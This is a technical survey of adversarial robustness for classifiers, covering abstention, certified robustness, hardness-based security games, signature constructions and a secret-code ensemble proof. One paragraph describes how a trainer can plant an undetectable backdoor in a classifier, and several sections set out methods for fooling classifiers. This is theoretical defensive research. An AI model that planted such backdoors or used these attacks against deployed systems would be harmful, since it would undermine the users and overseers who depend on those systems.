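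A bound of 7.6% allows about 760 errors in a batch of 10,000. The attacker in the challenge needs only one error, on one particular x, so the batch guarantee doesn't make any single challenge point secure. The guarantee also limits abstentions only on honest inputs. If an attacker replaces 30% of the batch, Rejectron may abstain on all the replaced inputs without violating the guarantee. Shi and colleagues score abstentions the same way.

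Later work studies inputs that arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. The classifier learns the true label after each round but never learns which inputs the attacker inserted. Every error counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was honest. The best results are in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026). If the classifier knows the distribution of honest inputs, the method makes at most 480 errors in a million rounds when d is 10, and on average abstains on at most two honest inputs.

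Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that if the learner doesn't know that distribution, errors and charged abstentions together must grow at least in proportion to √T over T rounds, even for some problems with d equal to 1. Their attacker divides the rounds into about √T blocks that all look alike, and only one of them contains honest inputs. Each abstention has a chance of about 1/√T of falling in the honest block, and each guess has a similar chance of being wrong, so either choice adds about 1/√T to the expected total each round. Blanchard and colleagues showed that a learner can make fewer errors by abstaining more, or the reverse, but can't escape the tradeoff.

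### Detecting an attack and correcting it

Instead of abstaining, a defender might spend more effort on a suspicious input and try to answer it correctly. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare these two defences in a protocol with three rounds:

1. The defender trains a model f and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
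2. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs.
3. The defender replies. In defence by detection, the reply only says whether the batch is suspicious. In defence by mitigation, it also contains a fresh set of answers, which may differ from those of f.

Both defences need a model f that is accurate on ordinary inputs, and both must rarely flag an ordinary batch. Detection succeeds if, with high probability, f makes few errors on any batch that the defender doesn't flag. Mitigation has the same condition, except that it applies to the fresh answers rather than to f's. All parties run in polynomial time, and the protocol limits how many labelled samples each may draw.

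For classification, a detection defence exists exactly when a mitigation defence does. To turn detection into mitigation, the defender returns the answers of f together with the flag. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender uses the mitigation defence to compute fresh answers, and flags the batch if that defence flags it or if the fresh answers differ too often from those of f.

Suppose the permitted error rate is 1% and the batch has 1,000 inputs. The proof sets the threshold at 40 differences between f's answers and the fresh ones. On an ordinary batch, each set of answers almost always has at most 20 errors, so the two differ at most 40 times and the defender raises no alarm. If the attacker finds a batch on which f makes more than 70 errors, and the two sets still differ at most 40 times, the fresh answers must contain more than 30 errors. A working mitigation defence rarely makes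 that many errors without raising a flag.

Unlike Tramèr's reduction, this one is efficient and needs no limit on the size of the change. But the equivalence doesn't produce a classifier that always has to answer, because a mitigation defence can still flag a batch instead of answering it correctly.

Comparing answers works only because each input has one right label. If a task has many valid outputs, as writing does, two good models will often answer the same input differently, so a difference doesn't mean that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser built a task of this kind where mitigation is possible but detection is not.

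In their task, every input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input of level k is another input whose level is higher by at least about √k. To answer inputs up to level k, a model needs a number of training samples proportional to k. An attacker given a model trained on K samples can feed each answer back in as the next input, reaching higher levels until the model fails. The attacker then encrypts the input on which the model failed, in a task where half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too. A detector can't tell this input from an ordinary one, however many samples it draws. But the input is only slightly above the levels the model can handle, so a defender can train a model that answers it correctly by drawing about √K more samples, which is on the order of a thousand when K is a million.

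The construction relies on strong cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task. Even so, it is a reason not to apply the rules of a classification challenge to systems that generate text, where a changed output doesn't indicate an error and the defender hasn't necessarily lost by failing to notice anything.

### An attacker who wants an abstention

Counting ω in the defender's favour makes sense when attackers alter their own input and suffer the consequences of an abstention, but not when somebody else suffers them. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that abstains on an altered speed limit sign. The car may be unable to choose a response, and a person may have to step in. Someone who put a sticker on the sign to cause trouble has then succeeded even though the classifier gave no wrong label.

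Training a classifier under rules that don't penalize abstention can make it very easy for an attacker to force abstentions. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT, a method that abstains when its confidence is low, on MNIST digits with a budget of 0.4. It abstained on only 1.82% of unaltered digits and scored 75.50% on Tramèr's measure. Yet for 99.30% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02, a twentieth of the budget, was enough to make it abstain.

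They propose penalizing an abstention according to the size of the change that caused it. The penalty for abstaining on an unaltered input is the same as for an error, and it falls as the change grows, because a heavily altered input may be impossible to label. In the simplest version, an abstention counts as a win for the attacker only if the change is within a smaller inner budget, while a wrong label counts anywhere within the full budget. Another version lowers the penalty steadily from 1 at no change to 0 at the full budget.

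Under the original rules, no attack with a budget of 0.4 succeeds against the point 0.5 on the number line, but a shift of −0.2 is enough to make the classifier abstain.

| When an abstention counts for the attacker | Result at 0.5 with a budget of 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Never | defender wins |
| For changes up to 0.1 | defender wins |
| For changes up to 0.25 | attacker wins with a shift of −0.2 |
| At a cost falling steadily from 1 to 0 | attacker scores 0.5 |
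| Always | attacker wins |

Charging for abstentions also reduces how much they can help. Chen and colleagues start from any two-class classifier and make it abstain within a chosen distance of its boundary. If the inner budget is a fraction α of the full budget ε, their theorem implies that, with the best choice of this distance, the original classifier has to withstand changes up to

(1 + α) · ε / 2

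When α is 0, this is Tramèr's factor of two. With a full budget of 8/255, the original classifier then has to withstand 4/255, and an inner budget of 2/255 raises that to 5/255. When α is 1, the advantage is gone. Because users may differ in how bad they consider an abstention, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results for every α from 0 to 1.

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) studies people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision from a classifier with a single input and a cut-off. If the decision-maker chooses optimally when to abstain, having the option never leaves them worse off, however large the penalty for abstaining, because they can always choose not to use it. The people who don't get a decision may still object. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data underrepresents some groups, as in software that guesses gender from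 faces and does badly on dark-skinned people, because the abstentions could also fall unevenly.

Some systems can't abstain. Garg and colleagues also use the example of traffic signs, where a classifier that acts in real time must output a label even if the image looks suspicious. They gave a separate construction for this case, again using an artificial task. A challenge for such a system should remove ω from the permitted outputs or count it as a win for the attacker. Results from a challenge that didn't penalize abstention don't apply to such a system. Tramèr's conversion would recover at most half the budget, and its search would be too slow for a moving car.

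## Deciding whether attacks must not exist or only be hard to find

Even when a challenge specifies the point, the budget, the attacker's access and the meaning of an abstention, a claim of security can mean two things. The first is that no successful change exists, so F(x + ρ) is F(x) or ω for every ρ in P. The second is that a successful change may exist, but no attacker within the stated limits finds one with more than a stated probability. The first claim implies the second, however much computing power the attacker has.

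Suppose a classifier mislabels an altered input x only when a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, maps 128 of x's bits to a certain stored value. The classifier's parameters are public, and the attacker may set those 128 bits freely. A successful change exists, so the claim that no attack exists is false, and an attacker with unlimited time could find the change by trying every pattern. But if no one can do better than guessing, an attacker who tries a trillion patterns succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

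Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that users cannot detect, as Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) recall in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. With the backdoor in place, a tiny change to an input controls the output. Such a classifier might withstand outside attackers and still fail against its maker, so anyone claiming that attacks are hard to find has to specify what the attacker knows as well as how much computing power the attacker has.

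### What a certificate proves

Research on certified robustness aims to prove that attacks do not exist within a given budget. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a radius around an input within which the classifier's answer cannot change, computed from the model itself. If the classifier labels x correctly and its certificate there is at least as large as the budget, every attack on x within that budget fails, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

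The most direct way to prove that a classifier is robust at an input x is to search for a successful change and show that there is none. Brau and colleagues call a program a complete verifier if it produces a counterexample whenever the classifier is not robust at x. Deciding whether a successful change exists is NP-complete for ordinary networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and standard attacks easily find successful changes for undefended networks, so it doesn't make these networks secure.

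A cheaper method uses the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how far the network's scores can move per unit of change in the input. Suppose the highest score is s₁ and the next highest is s₂. For Euclidean distance, a valid certificate is

C(x) = (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 · L)

With scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and L = 1, the certificate is 0.28. A small L is hard to get. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L for the whole network, but for 50 layers with a constant of 1.5 each, that bound is about 600 million, which makes the certificate useless. Designers therefore build each layer so that it cannot increase distances, and train the network to keep its top two scores far apart.

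*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. The last column of the table shows its certified accuracy divided by its ordinary accuracy, which is the share of possible challenge points that have a certificate.

| Images | Euclidean budget | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Challenge points certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 88% |
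| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 60% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 72% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 55% |

These are strong guarantees for small budgets. A Euclidean budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values by one level each. The usual ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every value by 8 levels, which is about twelve times as large a change in Euclidean distance. Lipschitz methods also lead the certified results for that ℓ∞ budget, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). A point without a certificate may still be safe, since the formula only gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest point with a different label.

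Randomised smoothing gives certificates for almost any classifier. The server adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that wins the vote. If the winner's share is at least p₁, the runner-up's is at most p₂ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certificate is

r = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) / 2

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is 0.64. The server estimates the shares from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and reducing that chance requires more copies.

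### Certificates for inputs that someone has already altered

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet amount to security. A deployed server has only the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. A certificate for that input shows that its neighbours get the same label, but the label may be wrong for all of them. A classifier that gave every input the same class with 75% of the vote would be certified on every input. Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who sees the certificates can use them to guide a search, that the usual certificates don't cover rotations, and that people may drop other protections because they hear the word "guarantee".

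The objection about altered inputs doesn't affect the challenge, where everyone knows x and its correct label before the attack. A server given the budget c can also address the objection with Tramèr's method of doubling the budget through abstention, using a quick certificate instead of a search. The server abstains whenever the certificate for the received input is smaller than c/2. If an attacker moved x by at most c to x̂ and the server gave the two inputs different labels without abstaining, the point halfway between them would be within c/2 of both, so the underlying classifier would have to give that point both labels, which is impossible.

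In that case, no successful change exists for any challenge point. With Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model and a threshold of 36/255, the server would have a true accuracy of 81.7% and withstand every change with a Euclidean norm of up to 72/255.

### A game for attackers with limited computing power

Garg and colleagues asked whether a classifier could be secure because attacks are hard to find, even though they exist. In their game, n sets the length of an input and b is the budget, measured as the number of positions in which two inputs differ.

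1. The challenger draws m labelled examples and trains a classifier h on them.
2. The challenger draws a fresh labelled input (x, y) and gives it to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query h, adapting each query to earlier answers, and may draw more labelled examples from the same source.
4. The attacker returns x′ and wins if x′ differs from x in at most b positions, h(x′) ≠ y and h(x′) ≠ ω. A separate rule covers an unaltered input.

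The risk under attack is the highest chance of winning that any permitted attacker has. Garg and colleagues model an attacker as a circuit and computing power as the circuit's size. A learning algorithm is computationally robust with risk at most R(n) if, for every polynomial s(n), there is a negligible function negl(n) such that

risk against circuits of size s(n) ≤ R(n) + negl(n)

Without a limit on the attacker's size, the definition becomes a claim about whether attacks exist, because an unlimited attacker finds a winning x′ whenever there is one. R(n) must be at least the natural error rate, since an attacker who receives a mislabelled input can return it unchanged. Garg and colleagues also accept a version that drops the negligible term and states fixed numbers, which suits a real classifier better.

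R(n) is an average over random inputs, so some inputs may be easy to attack. The attacker can draw fresh examples but doesn't receive the training examples.

A claim in this form is falsifiable, a term Garg and colleagues take from the cryptographer Moni Naor. Someone who says they can break the classifier can prove it by playing the game, because all the challenger's steps are efficient. Suppose the claimed risk is 10% and an attacker wins 20 games out of 100. If the claim were true, an attacker would win that many or more in only about one in 500 such series. The challenger needs an efficient way to draw labelled inputs, but for images a large enough pool of fresh labelled photographs will do.

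Under the error-region definition, a claim might not be falsifiable in this way, because the challenger may have no efficient way to compute the true label of x′.

### A classifier that checks signatures

Garg and colleagues then used digital signatures to build a task where attacks exist but are hard to find. A signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check whether a signature belongs to a message, but no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message without the signing key.

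The construction starts from any task and any classifier h with natural error α. In the first attempt, whoever generates the data attaches a signature to each input x, and the new classifier abstains if the signature doesn't match. The learner then needs the verification key, which it can't get from labelled examples alone, and nobody without the signing key can generate new examples.

To avoid both problems, Garg and colleagues generate a new pair of keys for every input and write the verification key into the input itself. On its own, this would let an attacker make another pair of keys, sign an altered x with it and replace the old verification key. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the verification key in an error-correcting code, which repeats information so that a decoder can recover the key even after someone changes a constant fraction of the encoded bits.

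An input therefore consists of x, its signature and the encoded verification key. The classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It returns h(x) if the signature is valid for x and abstains otherwise.

An efficient attacker who stays within the code's limit cannot change the decoded key. Replacing only the signature achieves nothing, because the classifier still returns h(x) or abstains. Altering x calls for a valid signature on the new x, which is a forgery. The proof turns any successful attacker into a forger:

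1. The forger receives a verification key, draws an ordinary labelled input (x, y) and asks for one signature on x.
2. The forger encodes the key, assembles the three parts and gives them to the attacker.
3. The attacker returns an altered input. If its x part is new and the classifier doesn't abstain, the attacker has forged a signature.
4. If the x part is unchanged, the attacker wins only if h was already wrong on x, which has probability α.

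The attacker's chance of winning is therefore at most α plus the chance of a forgery, which is negligible.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can find a valid signature by trying every possible one. If h gives a wrong answer after b changes to x, this attacker needs those b changes and at most ℓ more, where ℓ is the length of the signature. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, signatures can be short enough that ℓ grows only as a power of the logarithm of n.

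Suppose x has 1,000 bits, the signature has 500 and the encoded key has 100,000. Suppose also that the code tolerates changes to 10% of the encoded key. If 20 changes to x are enough to fool h, an unlimited attacker needs at most 520 changes in total. An efficient attacker fails even with 10,000 changes, about a tenth of the whole input.

The budget of 10,000 is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of it comes from the encoded key, which has nothing to do with the original task. The budget is ten times the length of x, so the attacker can replace x completely, but the attack still fails for lack of a signature.

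The classifier also contains no secret information. The forger in the proof can answer all the attacker's queries because h and the signature check are public, so showing the attacker the parameters would change nothing. Only the signing key for each input stays secret.

*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) uses digital signatures to show that the number of parameters a model needs can also depend on which attackers it must withstand. In the paper's task, a learner needs only a few parameters to withstand computationally efficient attackers but many to withstand computationally unlimited ones, because unlimited attackers can replace a signed label with the opposite label and forge a valid signature for it.

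### The same gap without abstention

Garg and colleagues use signatures differently for classifiers that must always answer. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key and n copies of one string. If the label is 1, the string is a valid signature of the message, and if the label is 0, it is random and not a valid signature. The classifier returns 1 if at least one copy is valid.

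An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes at least n changes and exceeds the budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires only one valid copy, but an efficient attacker cannot produce it. The risk against efficient attackers is therefore negligible. An unlimited attacker can find a valid signature and write it over one copy with at most ℓ changes. This works on every input with label 0, which is half of all inputs, so the classifier is right at most half the time under attack.

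A small change to the classifier would stop the unlimited attacker too. If the classifier went by the majority of the copies, an attacker would have to alter about half of them, which also exceeds the budget. The theorem compares two kinds of attacker against one classifier, and Garg and colleagues say that a result of this type doesn't rule out a better classifier for the same task.

They get a stronger result by applying the first construction to a task for which no efficient learning algorithm finds a robust classifier. For the new task, every classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn fails against attackers with unlimited computing power, but there is a classifier that withstands efficient attackers.

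### Why the gap needs hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a learning algorithm has risk at most α against efficient attackers but at least β against unlimited ones, and β exceeds α by a non-negligible margin. If there are also efficient ways to draw examples and check the distance between inputs, then NP contains problems that are hard on average, not just in the worst case.

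The proof uses the game to generate logical formulas. A program trains h, draws (x, y) and writes the statement "some x′ within the budget has h(x′) ≠ y" as a formula whose variables are the bits of x′. A solution to the formula is a successful attack. A fraction β of the formulas have a solution, but an efficient solver finds one for at most a fraction α of the formulas.

If α is 10% and β is 60%, about 600 of every 1,000 formulas have solutions, and an efficient solver can solve about 100. The program can bundle the 1,000 formulas into one puzzle that requires solving 350 of them. Such a puzzle almost always has an answer, and a solver that could answer nearly all such puzzles would solve more than 10% of single formulas. Combining many bundles makes an efficient solver's chance of success negligible.

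If every problem in NP were easy on average, an efficient attacker would therefore do about as well as an unlimited one in this game. Any claim that a classifier is secure only because attacks are hard to find thus relies on the unproved assumption that some problems in NP are hard on average, even if the designer doesn't state it. Garg and colleagues left open whether such a classifier would also give useful cryptography, such as a one-way function. This would require a way to generate the hard puzzles together with their solutions.

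### Data on which efficient attacks succeed

On some kinds of data, limited computing power hardly hinders an attacker. Earlier theorems established that, for strings of random bits, a few changes are enough to make a classifier err on almost any input, but gave no method for finding those changes. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found an efficient method that works on any product distribution, meaning that each of the n coordinates is drawn independently. If the classifier's natural error is a constant, such as 1%, their attacker makes it wrong on almost every input by changing on the order of √n coordinates.

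*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) improved the method so that it works from any natural error that isn't negligible. The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, the attacker draws many random completions of the input so far and checks them to estimate the chance of an error. The attacker then switches the coordinate to the value that makes an error most likely, but only if the switch would multiply that chance by at least e^λ or if keeping the current value would divide it by at least e^λ.

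If a classifier reads strings of four random bits and errs only on 0000, the chance of an error is 1/16 before any bit is known. If the first bit is 0, the chance rises to 1/8, and the attacker leaves the bit alone. If it is 1, the chance drops to zero, so the attacker changes it to 0. The attacker does the same with each of the other bits, so the string always becomes 0000 and the classifier errs.

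The 2018 method used a fixed step of about 1/√n instead of a factor. It could miss a drop to zero if the chance was already smaller than the step, so it stopped working for natural errors below about 1/√n. With factors, and with exact values for the chances, the average number of changes for a natural error of ε is at most

ln(1/ε)/λ + nλ/2

With the best choice of λ, this becomes √(2n · ln(1/ε)), or about 303 changes for 10,000 coordinates and an error of 1%. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs about 230 changes to reach an error from 99% of random bit strings, so the efficient attacker does nearly as well.

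Etesami and colleagues also showed that some simpler methods need exponentially many queries, including methods that choose all their queries in advance and methods that only query points within the budget. Their attacker has to query inputs far from x, although its final answer is close to x. A challenge that allows only one batch of queries rules out this attack, but the lower bound covers methods meant to work on any set of errors, so one batch could still be enough to attack a particular classifier.

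These attacks don't contradict the signature construction, because a signature depends on all of x. When coordinates are independent, an attacker can change one, fill in the rest at random and still have an ordinary input. In the signed task, changing one bit of x makes the signature invalid. So, by this measure of distance, efficient attackers can do much worse than unlimited ones only on tasks where parts of the input depend on each other.

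The pixels of a photograph depend on each other, and Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for images or speech. The attacks can handle dependent coordinates only if the attacker intervenes while a random process is still generating the input, so that later coordinates adjust to each change. An attacker with a finished photograph can't do that. Like the existence theorems, the attacks also count as successes changes to the true label, which wouldn't win the challenge.

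### How large an advantage in computing power has to be

"Polynomial time" is a coarse limit, since it treats an attacker with a thousand times the defender's resources as the defender's equal. Gluch and colleagues compare circuit sizes instead. They proved that if a circuit somewhat smaller than √S can learn a classification task, then there is an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. If S is 10¹², the smaller side has well under a million gates.

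The attack is a batch of inputs that no small defender can answer well or distinguish from an ordinary batch. These inputs may be arbitrarily far from ordinary ones. The result also guarantees little about any single input. With one choice of constants, the defence either keeps errors to 25% of the batch or flags it at a rate that differs from the ordinary rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. For tasks with many valid answers, the theorem fails when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. Using strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues built such a task that has neither the attack nor the defence.

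### When hardness hinders the learner

Computational hardness can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from a fairly small number of examples.

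They then constructed a task where computation is the obstacle. A simple linear classifier does well on ordinary inputs, and a classifier that withstands large changes exists. But no efficient algorithm that uses only averages over the data can find a classifier that withstands even small changes. Most of the usual training methods are algorithms of this kind.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended this to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Each input in its task is one bit followed by a long string. The bit gives the class, and the string comes from a pseudorandom generator in class 0 and is truly random in class 1. A learner can classify every unaltered input correctly by reading the first bit. If an attacker sets that bit to 0, the classifier has to tell pseudorandom strings from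 random ones. That is infeasible without a secret called a trapdoor, which the learner has no efficient way to find.

In this task, the learner faces a computationally hard problem, while the attacker changes one bit and needs hardly any computing power. In the signature construction, the attacker faces the hard problem. "Adversarial examples are a matter of computational hardness" could describe either case, so anyone who mentions hardness in a security claim has to specify whether the problem is hard for the attacker or the learner.

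In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed that the trapdoor helps against only a constant number of changed bits, because the classifier has to try every possible set of changes. They used an error-correcting code to build a task that has an efficient robust classifier, which tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find that classifier. They also built tasks that have robust classifiers but no efficient ones. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) reached the related conclusion that building robustness in during training can be strictly harder than attacking.

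Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard in their sense, the task would yield a one-way function and, under further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image tasks produced cryptography. Their optimistic reading is that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have an efficient way to learn one, which nobody has discovered yet. The argument is only suggestive, because they count a task as hard to learn only if a single efficient attacker can defeat every efficient learner.

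The newest result supporting the optimistic reading, by Lange and colleagues, applies to inputs with a Gaussian distribution. They consider all classifiers for which the share of inputs within distance r of the decision boundary is at most Kr, for every r. Their algorithm learns a classifier whose error is at most ε above the best in this class and whose share of inputs within r of the boundary is within a constant factor of Kr. For all other inputs, no change of size up to r alters the label, so attacks of that size do not exist.

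Computing how much a polynomial varies within distance r of each input is NP-hard in general, which makes it impractical to penalise that variation directly when fitting the polynomial to data. Lange and colleagues instead add a coordinate, a, to the polynomial to represent distance. They require the polynomial to change at least as fast when a changes as when the input moves the same distance. After some smoothing, its values at a = r and a = −r then limit how much it can vary nearby. The algorithm can enforce this requirement efficiently.

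An "efficient" running time can still be impractically long. When Kr is at most about ε, it is d raised to a power of about K²/ε². For a CIFAR-10 photograph (d = 3,072), with K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10³⁴⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Lange and colleagues say that provable robustness for large systems is still far off.

### What carries over to image classifiers

Garg and colleagues left open whether a natural task such as image classification can have security that depends on attackers' limited computing power. They see reason for hope because a large input can be altered in exponentially many ways, which leaves room for a large difference between efficient and unlimited search. But strings of independent bits can also be altered in exponentially many ways, and efficient attackers do almost as well on them as unlimited ones. A large number of possible changes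 is therefore weak evidence by itself that such security is possible.

The signature construction doesn't transfer directly to photographs, which don't come with signatures. If each picture carried its own key, anyone free to submit a whole new file could generate a key and sign any picture. A server could prevent this by accepting only pictures signed by cameras it trusts. But a camera's signature shows only that nobody has altered the file since the camera made it, so it doesn't stop attacks that change the scene itself, such as a sticker on a road sign or a disguised face.

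For an existing image classifier, one can at least measure the share of challenge points where this kind of security is possible. Suppose certificates cover 60% of the points and the best attacks succeed on 20%. For the remaining 20%, there may be no successful changes, but the certificates are too weak to show it. There may also be successful changes that a better attack would find. Or the changes may exist and be truly hard to find, and only in that case does the classifier have computational security without the stronger kind. Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates that cover only attackers with bounded computing power, which might account for some of these points.

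On a small network, a complete verifier could sometimes determine whether successful changes are absent or only hard to find. If it found some where long-running attacks had failed, those changes would be hard to find for the attacks tried, though a new attack might still find them easily. Ordinary training isn't designed to make the search hard. By the converse theorem, if successful changes existed but remained hard to find, the network would be a source of problems that are hard on average. This would resemble the accidental cryptography that Degwekar and colleagues doubt they would find in image tasks. A designer who wants successful changes to remain hard to find has better reason to expect this after deliberately building in a secret. Garg and colleagues put a secret in the inputs, and Shi and colleagues put one in the random bits used to build the classifier.

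## Proving security by reduction: an ensemble with hidden random labels

Shi and colleagues train an ensemble of many binary classifiers on the same public data. Each one learns to separate a random group of classes from the rest, and the server keeps that group secret. An attacker who has the data and the training algorithm still doesn't know which task any classifier has learned.

### Codewords and votes

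The method of combining the members comes from Dietterich and Bakiri's *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They gave each class a string of bits, its codeword, and trained a two-way classifier to predict each bit. To label a new input, they ran all the classifiers and chose the class whose codeword differed from the output string in the fewest positions (the smallest Hamming distance). In one of their codes for the ten digits, any two of the 15-bit codewords differ in at least seven positions, so up to three classifiers can be wrong without changing the answer.

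Dietterich and Bakiri designed their codes with care. Shi and colleagues instead choose every bit at random, keep the whole code secret and let the ensemble abstain. With N classes, M two-way classifiers and a threshold r, the server does the following:

1. It fills a table of N rows and M columns with plus and minus signs by flipping a fair coin for each cell. The row for a class is its codeword.
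2. For each column, it replaces every label in the training data with that column's sign for the class, and trains a two-way classifier on the result.
3. Given an input, it runs all M classifiers and finds the codeword nearest to the string of outputs.
4. It returns that codeword's class if the distance is less than Mr, and ω otherwise.

Here is a small table with four classes and ten classifiers.

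| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| dog | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | − |
| ship | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| truck | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | + |

The first classifier learns to separate cats and ships from dogs and trucks. If r is 0.2, the ensemble names a class only when the classifiers' outputs differ from that class's codeword in fewer than two positions. It therefore still answers "cat" when one classifier is wrong about a picture of a cat, but abstains when two are wrong. The codewords for cat and dog differ in positions 1, 3, 6, 7 and 10. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" has to flip at least four of those five outputs and leave nearly all the others unchanged. Flipping only three gives a string at distance 3 from the cat codeword and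 2 from the dog codeword, so the ensemble abstains.

The threshold has to be larger than the members' natural error rate. With 200 classifiers and a threshold of r = 0.1, the ensemble almost always labels a picture on which each member has a 5% chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10%, the ensemble abstains about half the time.

### The simpler challenge

A reduction needs a simpler system to reduce to, and here it is a single two-way classifier f with a random split z. The attacker gets the challenge point x, its class y and another class t, and knows that the split puts y on the plus side and t on the minus side. Coin flips decide the sides of the other N − 2 classes, and the attacker can't query f. The attacker must return one change ρ from P that alters the classifier's output for as many splits as possible:

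Pr[f(x + ρ) ≠ f(x)] > 1 − δ

The probability is over the random splits, and δ is the failure rate the attacker is allowed.

The security assumption is that every permitted change fails on a random split with probability at least δ. Shi and colleagues give two reasons for choosing it. First, an attacker with no queries can do little except compute transfer attacks from models trained on the public data, so there are fewer attacks to study. Second, δ doesn't need to be close to 1, because the ensemble amplifies its members' resistance.

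Their formal version has no fixed δ and instead requires that, for every positive c, the failure rate is at least 1/N^c once N is large enough. This is stronger than the "non-negligible" rate in their verbal description. A rate of 1/N² is non-negligible, but the theorem gives no protection when the failure rate is below 2r, and they suggest setting r at around 1/N. The formal version also implies nothing about a classifier with ten classes, so applying the theorem to a real classifier requires a number for δ.

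### The theorem

Suppose an attacker can beat the ensemble with probability ε after one batch of Q nonadaptive queries. According to the theorem, the attacker can then almost always find a change whose failure rate on a random split is less than

2 · (r + √(ln(1/ε) / 2M))

With M = 200, r = 0.1 and a 1% chance of beating the ensemble, this is about 0.41. If every permitted change fails on at least half of all splits, no such attacker exists. Turned round, the theorem limits the attacker's chance of success whenever r is less than δ/2:

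ε < exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

With M = 200, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the exponent is −400 × 0.15² = −9, so the bound is about 0.00012. With δ = 0.3, the bound is 0.37. With δ = 0.2, the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, which gives no guarantee. So r has to lie between the members' natural error rate and δ/2, and adding classifiers helps only if that error rate is below δ/2.

### The proof in order

1. The attacker faces a classifier f₁ with a hidden split and can't query it. The attacker trains M − 1 more classifiers on random splits, using the public data. Together with f₁, they form an ensemble exactly like the server's.
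2. The attacker runs the attack on this ensemble and answers its queries with only the M − 1 known classifiers. Lemma A.1 is meant to guarantee that the missing vote almost never changes an answer, so the attack returns the same ρ as it would against all M.
3. The proof applies Lemma A.1 to each of the M classifiers in turn. If the answers don't depend on any one of them, neither does ρ. The proof then treats the M events "ρ changes the output of this classifier" as independent and equally likely.
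4. To make the ensemble return t, the outputs on x + ρ must differ from t's codeword in fewer than Mr positions. In about half the columns, y and t have the same sign, and the attacker may get a match there without doing anything. In the other columns, ρ has to change the output, which it does with probability at most 1 − δ. The chance of a match in any one position is therefore at most 1 − δ/2.
5. The expected number of mismatches is at least Mδ/2, and the attacker needs fewer than Mr. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random events can stray from its average, gives the bound.

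In the example with M = 200 and δ = 0.5, the attacker should expect at least 50 mismatches and can afford only 19.

### The lemma about queries

The check that follows is this reference's own. Lemma A.1 limits the chance that a single classifier's vote can affect the answer to a query. In its sharper form, the limit is

4N · √((1 − r) / (2πMr)) · 2^(−M(1 − H(r)))

where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). For M = 100, N = 10 and r = 0.1, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

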